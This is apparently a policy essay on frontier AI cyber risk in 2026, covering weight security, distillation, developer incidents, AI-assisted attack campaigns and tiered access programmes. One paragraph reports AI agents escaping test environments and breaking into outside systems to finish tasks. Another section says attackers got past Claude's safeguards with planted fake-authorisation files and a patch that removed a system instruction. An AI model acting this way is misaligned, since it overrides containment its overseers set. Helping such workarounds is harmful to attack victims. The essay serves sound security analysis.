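The essay recommends that companies list all such internal models, assess each one automatically, and give stronger protection to any that pose more risk than the company's best public model. OpenAI's framework already requires extra controls during development for models at its "Critical" level, but a small internal variant may never go through the tests that would identify it as critical, so the list has to come first. Anthropic has published an inventory of this kind, grouped by model name.

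Strict controls slow down researchers, who may find ways around them or leave. The essay therefore proposes that companies survey staff before tightening the rules, and that they spend some of the very large sums they have raised on security tools that interfere less with ordinary work.

### Copying an ability without stealing the weights

Distillation bypasses all of these protections. A rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. The rival may get much of the stronger model's ability, though not an exact copy, and can leave every refusal out of the training data.

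Collecting a stronger model's answers can cost a rival little. Suppose the rival wants a million worked answers of 2,000 tokens each, and the model costs $25 per million tokens. The full set would cost $50,000. If the rival spread the work across 2,000 accounts, each would ask 500 questions, which looks like ordinary use by a busy customer. These figures are invented, and real attempts may need far more data, especially for long tasks such as breaking into a network. Still, no single account needs to stand out, which is probably why developers look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

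Meserole distinguishes ordinary distillation, which has many legitimate uses, from the "adversarial" kind that rivals carry out on an industrial scale in violation of a provider's terms. He told the House subcommittee that foreign governments' hackers can use models produced by adversarial distillation against the United States, and that everyone else can too if someone publishes the models. He speaks for an industry body whose members lose business to distilled models, but the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

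Distillation may not explain much of GLM-5.3's progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in *GLM-5.3* that the progress was "really not a distillation story". Z.ai's description of the model's training also suggests this. The company built many simulated workspaces, used AI agents to create more, and had automatic graders score the model's attempts. It counted a grader's scores only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

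Lambert's view is also supported by the fact that Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. GLM-5.3 came close to that model at building browser exploits, but Z.ai would have had trouble collecting enough of its answers to learn from. Z.ai could still have learned from weaker public models at an earlier stage, which Lambert's argument about one release doesn't rule out.

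If distillation explained the short capability lag, closed developers could lengthen it and give defenders more time by policing their accounts. Better account monitoring will help less if Chinese developers are improving mainly through their own training.

### Incidents at the developers in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made the most detailed promises but also had the most publicised failures. In October, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed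 research standards (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, October 2026).

The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, it is an example of the insider threat that level 3 is meant to cover, although recording executives' conversations is easier than stealing a model.

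During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems to complete their tasks. Independent researchers described a similar escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, the same set of tasks that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. Those tasks involved breaking into systems, and the test environment failed to contain the agents working on them.

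OpenAI had another lapse in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Some of the incidents are more relevant to the theft of weights than others. The intrusion by Cathedral reached business records, which companies usually keep on separate systems from their models. The escapes are more worrying because they happened in the part of the company that handles the strongest models and their most dangerous tests. A developer's response is also evidence. A company that cared only about speed would probably not have stopped valuable work for eleven days.

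### Scorecards, staff testimony and resident evaluators

People often explain such incidents by a company's culture, which is hard to observe from outside. Scorecards are the easiest evidence to find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and no company scored above a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The index relies heavily on published documents and companies' own survey answers, so it partly measures how willing companies are to explain their practices.

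The limits of a checklist are easy to see in METR's comparison, which records whether each policy contains nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, weight security and conditions for stopping development. Counting them up gives this result:

| Developer | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
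| Naver, NVIDIA | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

Six developers get full marks, including three whose thresholds lead to different conclusions about model C. Model C clearly crossed Amazon's threshold and did not reach the outcomes in Meta's policy, yet Amazon scores lower than Meta. METR didn't design its comparison as a ranking, and using it as one would favor policies that cover more topics, regardless of how strict they are. The low scores are more useful, because a policy with no conditions for halting deployment is missing something important, however well the rest is written.

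A developer's staff know things that its documents leave out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

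Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because Robinson worked on the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI. But neither people who resign in protest nor those who stay and speak well of their employer are a random sample of staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in one sale, an average of $11 million each. Testimony about a specific event, such as a test that managers skipped, is more useful than a general verdict from either group because other people can check it.

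Outside evaluators who work inside the company could do that checking. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each works within an agreed scope, and that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

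Resident evaluator arrangements are too new to have produced much evidence, and they are voluntary, as are the audits that companies have agreed to under the White House Accord. Their value will depend on details such as whether evaluators can examine internal models that nobody asked them to test. For now, having resident evaluators counts modestly in a developer's favour, mainly because it makes false statements about security riskier for the company.

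All of this evidence suffers from disclosure bias. The public learns of only some incidents:

public incidents = actual incidents × share the developer notices × share that becomes public

Suppose that an open developer has ten incidents in a year, notices eight and discloses six. A secretive developer has 20, notices ten and discloses one. Anyone who ranked the two by their public record would prefer the secretive developer, even though it had twice as many incidents. If customers and regulators punish the open developer, they also give it a reason to disclose less next year.

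Incidents that outsiders discovered partly correct for selective disclosure, because the developer had no choice about revealing them. Examples include Cathedral's intrusion, Kimi K3's escape, and the files and source code that Anthropic exposed in March. This record is still skewed toward famous companies, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to them and a start-up gets more publicity from breaking into Anthropic than into Mistral.

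A developer with no reported incidents and no outside reviewers should count as unknown rather than safe. How much that uncertainty matters depends on what the developer keeps private. Z.ai and Moonshot publish their best weights, so there is little left to steal after a release. If a closed developer has a strong model and few outside reviewers, poor security could let someone steal the model and use it without restrictions, without any public announcement.

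## Checking whether attacks have followed the less guarded models

The best evidence that attackers pick whichever model gives them the most usable help would be cases where an attacker gave up on one model because it refused and finished the job with another. An attacker's use of an open-weight model is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have picked it for its price and could have managed with a closed one. A rise in attacks soon after a model's release is weaker still, since other things change in the same months. Attackers who stay with closed models when an open one would do the job would count against the idea.

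### The rise in attacks since September

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, a phrase that doesn't specify the size of the increase. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission, so the agency's explanation covers both open and closed models.

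A hacking framework is a harness built for attack. The operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and has a model choose the next move, often against many targets at once. The NCSC saw ARTEX more than any other framework. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), a Chinese developer published it in July for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Attackers adopted it within weeks. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but by then other people had copied it more than 12,000 times.

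The withdrawal did little to stop the spread of ARTEX. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belong to researchers, and news of the attacks probably attracted new users. Still, a developer who tries to take back model weights should expect roughly the same result.

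Traces of ARTEX turned up in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October, according to IntelFusions.

American agencies have given dates but few figures. In an alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August and reported that the attackers in South Korea had taken personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, warned of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks, but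 didn't separate attempts from break-ins. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that officials blamed technical faults, rather than attacks, for most of the recent large outages in the United States.

Two espionage campaigns give a better idea of scale. Microsoft linked one to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, which got into the software supplier ConnectWise and tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, it went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike tied the other to Vapor Panda, a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, counts nine confirmed break-ins in that campaign, under 5% of the targets. An attacker can accept a low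 success rate when software does most of the work.

### More flaws, but no matching rise in exploitation

Serious flaws also emerged in October, in a wave that people in the industry called "Black October". One was nicknamed PHP2Shell. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws that month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) attributes this figure to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. Defenders had found and repaired most of these flaws, so the wave is partly good news.

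Martin also reported that in early November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. CrowdStrike judged in October that practical obstacles would probably limit the immediate use of PHP2Shell. But both judgements came when attackers had had only weeks to work on October's flaws.

The increase in new flaws and the rise in attacks seem largely separate. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploiting were new. They included forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which an AI agent can find in minutes.

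### Documented cases by model

Investigators know which models some attackers used because the attackers were careless. CrowdStrike studied four groups that had left their AI set-ups open on web servers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article on the research, lists the models. Vapor Panda also left a control server exposed at times. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and mentions a second commercial model.

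Two broader collections add to these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases the company disrupted on its own service. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) describes logs of prompts that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, gathered from attackers' own computers.

| Attackers | Period | Models or tools | How investigators knew |
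|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish- and English-speaking group that broke into at least 15 Argentine health organisations | May–August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Exposed servers |
| Chinese-speaking group that broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia | May–August 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Exposed servers |
| Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups | May–August 2026 | Claude, DeepSeek or both | Exposed servers |
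| Attacker on South Korean banks | By late September 2026 | Claude, alongside ARTEX | Exposed folders |
| Vapor Panda | October 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Exposed control server |
| Misuse that Anthropic disrupted | December 2025–August 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | The company's own monitoring |
| Attackers in the Talos collection | Published August 2026 | Tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini | Logs on attackers' computers |

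Claude appears in most rows of the table, and DeepSeek appears in several, usually alongside Claude. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the models that have caused the most alarm, appear in none. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may explain this, but CrowdStrike found that attackers nearly always used older models, partly because they cost less.

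### Why closed models appear so often

Which attacks become public depends partly on who can detect them, since developers can monitor their own services but not downloaded models. Suppose attackers carry out 50 attacks with closed models and 50 with open ones. If monitoring uncovers 20% of the closed-model attacks and investigators find 2% of the open-model attacks by chance, the public hears of ten attacks with closed models and one with an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. The Talos collection is also skewed toward closed models, because it consists of logs left by cloud-based AI tools.

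CrowdStrike's cases are better evidence, since an exposed server reveals the use of an open model as readily as a closed one. These cases still mostly involve Claude. The sample is small and includes only attackers careless enough to leave their servers exposed, but they seem to have preferred a closed model.

All four groups could do so because they got round Claude's safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. Many put files in the model's working folder that appeared to show approval. The Chinese-speaking group used a patch to try to remove an instruction telling Claude Code to help only with authorised testing. Claude, a closed model, blocked too few attempts to make an open model the better option for attackers.

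This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding in September that simple attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The company may have tested newer models or stricter filters than these groups faced. The groups also had months to work out what would get through.

Capability probably mattered too. AISI had found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks and far cheaper, but worse at long attacks. The group that attacked Argentine health organisations used both models, with a Claude Code agent directing the steps of each attack.

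Some direct evidence shows that attackers switch models when it suits them, though not how often. CrowdStrike reported that the groups used several models to take advantage of differences in their safeguards. Talos watched one attacker abandon a censored model for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's senior vice president, pointed out that safeguards differ between models "even from one company", so a developer's weakest safeguards may be on an older model it still sells.

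### Saxe's emergency and Lambert's second thoughts

Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, considers GLM-5.2 a more urgent danger than Mythos because attackers can run it privately. In June, a week after its release, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging had protected the public more than refusals had. Attackers who used a closed model had to keep setting up fake accounts and getting around its refusals, and even when they succeeded, the developer's logs could later reveal their targets and methods. GLM-5.2 was the first widely respected open-weight model able to carry out long tasks, and anyone with eight high-end chips could run it without leaving such a record. Saxe expected a black market in hosting it and wanted defenders to get the strongest closed models quickly, even if some attackers got them as well.

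Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers were soon discussing on Russian-language forums how to get around GLM-5.2's refusals. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use weren't very good.

CrowdStrike's cases don't fit Saxe's prediction well, because the groups still relied on Claude during a summer when GLM-5.2 was free to download. Some had an easier way to hide, such as the Chinese-speaking group, which reached Claude through a proxy service in China. Such a service can conceal who a customer is even if the developer still sees the requests. However, logging is unlikely to deter people who leave their own servers open. Saxe's argument is mainly about careful attackers, who could have moved to private models without anyone noticing.

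Nathan Lambert began from the opposite view, writing in early autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert used GLM-5.3, which had reached about the same level, as a stand-in. Its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends, and contrasted this with podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning of "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

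Black October followed, and on 30 October Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert still distinguished between technology companies working hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down.

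The comparison with GLM-5.3 is limited because the defenders in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. A quiet September is some evidence about releasing such a model after defenders have had a head start, but much weaker evidence about releasing it in April without one. A month is also a short time for attackers to build a new model into their work and for victims to notice attacks.

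Even so, Lambert's forecast of an acceleration has proved more accurate than the warnings of disaster. The NCSC reported faster, cheaper attacks on familiar weaknesses and thought good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Lambert and Saxe also disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want defenders to have strong models.

### From a browser flaw to stolen files

In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox patches into working exploits for about $1,000 per release. The result was a website that could take files from a visitor's computer. Lambert points out that building such a site is one step toward causing harm. An attacker also has to bring Firefox users to the site before their browsers update, find files worth having, and profit from them without getting caught.

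Suppose a criminal sends a link to 10,000 people, 500 click on it, and 20 of those use Firefox. If half of the 20 haven't updated and the exploit cost $1,000, the attack gets files from ten people at $100 each, not counting the cost of sending the links. A free exploit would save the attacker $1,000 but wouldn't increase the number of victims.

The speed at which attackers write an exploit can change the result far more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites earlier research in which people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. If only one of the 20 Firefox users is still unprotected after three weeks, a specialist paid $15,000 for that time gets one victim. The flaw is then a bad investment for the specialist but a reasonable one for someone with GLM-5.3. These figures are invented, apart from the $1,000 and the three weeks, but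 they illustrate why faster updates may do more good than trying to keep every exploit out of criminals' hands.

### The organisations with the weakest defences

Many organisations don't update their software quickly. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, have too few security staff and fall behind on basic practice. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

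Weak defences can be a reasonable gamble while attacks are expensive. An attack pays only if

chance of success × value of what the attacker gains > cost of the attack

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining $20,000 from a clinic, an expected return of $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth doing. If a framework and a cheap model bring the cost down to $100, it is. A bank where the attacker has a 1% chance of gaining $5 million, an expected return of $50,000, was worth attacking at either cost. Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to reach many organisations that had been relying on criminals being too busy or too few.

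Garfinkel and Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, the attacker gains, because any flaw they find is probably one the defender has missed. At high levels, the defender gains, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually find nearly all of them. This supports the earlier suspicion that one shared model can protect a software company and endanger a school.

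The record from 2026 partly supports this. The victims included health organisations in Argentina and several Indonesian government sites, and the Indonesian-speaking group that attacked the government sites was the least skilled of the four. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the groups got into "numerous organizations" with simple harnesses. Skill still helps, and Talos found that novices generally got poor results from AI, but poor tools may be enough against a poorly secured target.

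Vapor Panda's targets don't fit the pattern, because foreign ministries and defence companies were already worth attacking by hand. Cornelißen reports that ARTEX was probably used to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission. Attacks that take less effort therefore seem to increase exposure both by adding victims who were previously not worth the trouble and by putting more pressure on those who always were.

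Detection widens the gap further. The NCSC says that the present frameworks are noisy and easy to spot, which helps organisations that monitor their networks but not, for example, a small council with no monitoring. Even an organisation with good security practices can be exposed through its suppliers. Storm-0940 took over identities belonging to ConnectWise's own software and used them to reach customers' systems.

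### What the timing can show about cause

The order of events makes it tempting to blame GLM-5.3.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| July | A developer publishes ARTEX |
| August | Malicious use of ARTEX begins, if not earlier |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September | The rise that the NCSC describes begins |
| October | Vapor Panda, Storm-0940 and attackers of Japanese companies use ARTEX |

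The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but the timing fits ARTEX equally well, and investigators have found ARTEX in the attacks, running with DeepSeek or alongside Claude. The type of attack also makes GLM-5.3 a less likely cause. The model's main advance was in building exploits, which attackers have little need for when they guess passwords and look for forgotten keys.

Some of the rise may be due to investigators getting better at recognizing ARTEX. The FBI says ARTEX can leave its own name in network traffic, so investigators would have found more of it once they knew what to look for.

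The most likely cause is a free framework, released when several open and closed models were already good enough to operate it. Open-weight models probably made the attacks cheaper and harder to trace. Removing them would have hindered Vapor Panda, but the attackers who persuaded Claude to help could have continued much as before.

GLM-5.3 may play a larger role in future attacks. If its effect is as large as its test scores suggest, groups that have never written their own exploits should start using exploits for newly patched flaws within days of the patch.

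## Deciding who gets the strongest cyber models

A developer that keeps its strongest model closed can let defenders use it before attackers have anything as good. Policy researchers call this differential access, which means shaping access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The developer has to tell defenders from attackers. Defenders have to repair the flaws they find, which was the slower step in 2026, before an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models have lately taken four to seven months to do so.

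### Matching the rules to the ability

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers developers a choice of three approaches along a continuum that gets stricter as a model's cyber abilities get more powerful.

| Approach | Ability it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders |
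| Manage access | Medium risk | Users the developer controls, with some defenders first |
| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as the skills of a state's hackers | A few selected defenders |

Even the strictest approach lets some defenders in. A companion memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, divides the decision into five steps:

1. Assess what the model can do, including what others could get from it with further training or better surrounding software.
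2. Set a goal, such as giving vulnerability researchers early use of the model.
3. Assess defenders by how securely they can handle the ability and how much others depend on them.
4. Choose one of the three approaches.
5. Put the policies and technical controls in place.

The last step has to continue after launch, because the developer must watch what approved users do and remove those who misuse the model.

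The two criteria in step 3 often conflict. A small hospital matters a great deal to its patients, but if it has no security staff, a thief may easily trick it into giving up its login to the model. Someone else may have to use the model on its behalf.

Developers should also redo step 1 whenever a rival publishes weights. Anthropic had good reason to restrict browser exploits in April, when only Mythos Preview could build them so well. From 28 August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good at that task. Restricting the same skill after that date still hinders attackers who can't run GLM-5.3, but it also hinders a lot of defenders. The IAPS scale ranks abilities by risk, and developers using it should also consider how far their model exceeds what freely available models can do.

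### Anthropic's move from fifty partners to three tiers

Project Glasswing began on 7 April as a clear example of denying access by default. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them because fixing their code protects everyone who uses it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements, bringing the total to roughly 200.

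A week later, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic said both were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. When Fable's filters detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they can stop Fable from answering and pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's figure that the filters divert under 5% of sessions. The rate could be much higher for security work, because most people never ask about security. If one session in ten concerned security and every diversion fell on those sessions, a 5% overall rate would mean that the filters interrupted half of them.

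On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate vetting scheme for security professionals. The *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
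| Main checks | Identity or business registration, multi-factor login | Also proof of testing work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

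The groups CrowdStrike studied got Claude to help with attacks by planting files that looked like permission to test a system. The checks for Red Team Access address this weakness by requiring evidence that is harder to fake. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. These requirements would inconvenience an ordinary criminal, but a state intelligence service could probably meet them. Anthropic also relies on applicants' own word for many of their security controls.

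An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for rejecting a genuine organisation, including that it could be legally compelled to hand over access or that it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic publishes limits on seats but no total for the programme, so outsiders can't tell how many people have a less restricted Claude.

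### OpenAI's verified users and Google's smaller part

OpenAI started with broader access. In April, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work, and announced a plan to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the plan as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who is using them.

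By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to IT Brief New Zealand: standard GPT-5.5 for everyone, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group doing authorised attacks under closer monitoring. OpenAI had mainly trained the Cyber version to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than the standard one.

OpenAI published an example of how Trusted Access changes a model's responses. When asked for an exploit for a known flaw in web software, the standard model declined and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for detecting attacks. With Trusted Access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable server and a working exploit to run against it.

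In August, OpenAI organised its Daybreak security programme into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI released the current top model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would initially get access. According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation needs Daybreak Red membership and separate approval for this model, and must use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor login.

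Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports the results that made OpenAI cautious. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research harness. OpenAI raised the model's rating from High to Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Widest group with extra access | Individuals and organisations with Defense Access | Verified defenders with Trusted Access |
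| Narrowest group | Specialized Access, up to 25 people per organisation | Daybreak Red customers with extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Published size | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June; no current total | "A select group" for GPT-6 Cyber |
| What changes at the top | Fewer safeguards on the same underlying model | A model with extra security training |

The two companies' access programmes have become more alike since Anthropic added a broad lower tier and OpenAI added a narrow upper one. For a defender choosing between them, the permitted tasks and the waiting time matter more than the programme's name.

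Google is harder to compare with them. In April 2025, it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations for research. It is also a Glasswing launch partner, and its cloud service sells access to Claude. None of this amounts to a tiered programme for Google's own strongest models, so a security team that wants a less restricted Gemini has much less information about how to get access.

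### The case for a small circle and for a wide one

In May, Anthropic explained its caution by writing that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview. If a developer can't rely on its safeguards, it has to rely on choosing trustworthy users, which is easier with 50 users than with 50,000.

A small circle can also deliver much of the benefit. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, over 200 million people are safer without ever touching the model. Each further member tends to look after less important software but brings its own chance of a leak. If every organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting the access escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. (The 1% is invented, and real organisations differ a lot.)

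OpenAI's case for broad access starts with the argument, made in its cybersecurity action plan, that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long. Anthropic agreed about the timing. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, it said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If everyone will soon face attackers with such a model, it seems odd to let only a few prepare with one.

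The NCSC found attackers using forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. These are mistakes within individual organisations, and repairs by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation won't remove them. A hospital has to search its own network for them, so shared repairs can't fully replace wider access to the strongest models.

Limiting access to a small group also gives commercial power to the companies that choose its members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners, while competitors outside the programme had to wait for access. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because some of the companies it vets compete with Claude Security, its code-scanning product, which runs on the latest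 Mythos model.

Both companies partly avoid this problem by giving customers the model's work without access to the model itself. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff run Claude on a customer's systems and hand over a finished report, so the customer never prompts the model. OpenAI lets vetted vendors build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

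This suits the small hospital from step 3 quite well. The security firm searches the hospital's network, and the developer has to trust only that firm. The hospital still has to pay the firm and find somebody to carry out the repairs. But organisations can now benefit from the model without having access to it themselves, which removes much of the conflict between the two positions.

### A vetting example with 100,000 applicants

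Any programme that admits a lot of people has to accept that it will let in some malicious applicants and reject some honest ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones.

| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 99,900 | 100 |
| Approved | 94,905 | 10 |
| Rejected | 4,995 | 90 |

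The programme admits 10 attackers and turns away 4,995 defenders. About 98% of the people it rejects are defenders, for the same reason that most refusals in the earlier example of security requests were mistakes.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much harm an attacker does with the model and how much good a defender does. The check stops 90 attackers at the cost of 4,995 defenders, or about 56 defenders per attacker. So it is worth having if

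harm from one admitted attacker > 56 × benefit from one admitted defender

That is easy to believe of a model that can write exploits for the Linux kernel, but it probably isn't true of one that explains suspicious log files, so the developer should check less there or not at all.

As the process gets stricter, the number of defenders rejected for each attacker stopped rises quickly. If everyone who passes goes through a second, independent check of the same quality, it stops nine of the remaining ten attackers but rejects another 4,745 defenders, or about 527 for each attacker stopped. Developers can justify a second check only for their most dangerous tier, which is roughly how Anthropic uses it.

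Letting rejected applicants reapply has the opposite effect. Anthropic allows this after seven days. If every rejected applicant reapplied once and the results were independent, the number of defenders denied access would fall from 4,995 to about 250, while the number of attackers admitted would rise from 10 to 19. In practice, a reviewer would remember a suspicious applicant, and an honest applicant could submit better documents, so the actual trade-off is likely to be more favourable.

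Attackers can also get in by stealing approved users' accounts. If they take over 0.1% of the honest accounts, they gain about 95, far more than the ten that passed the check. Securing accounts may therefore matter more than screening applicants. This helps explain some tedious conditions in Anthropic's programme, such as access keys that expire within seven days and, from 15 December, phishing-resistant login methods for every tier.

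Anthropic normally requires enrolled users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. The data requirement may deter some honest users, because a company investigating a break-in may not want to send stolen passwords and customer records to an AI provider.

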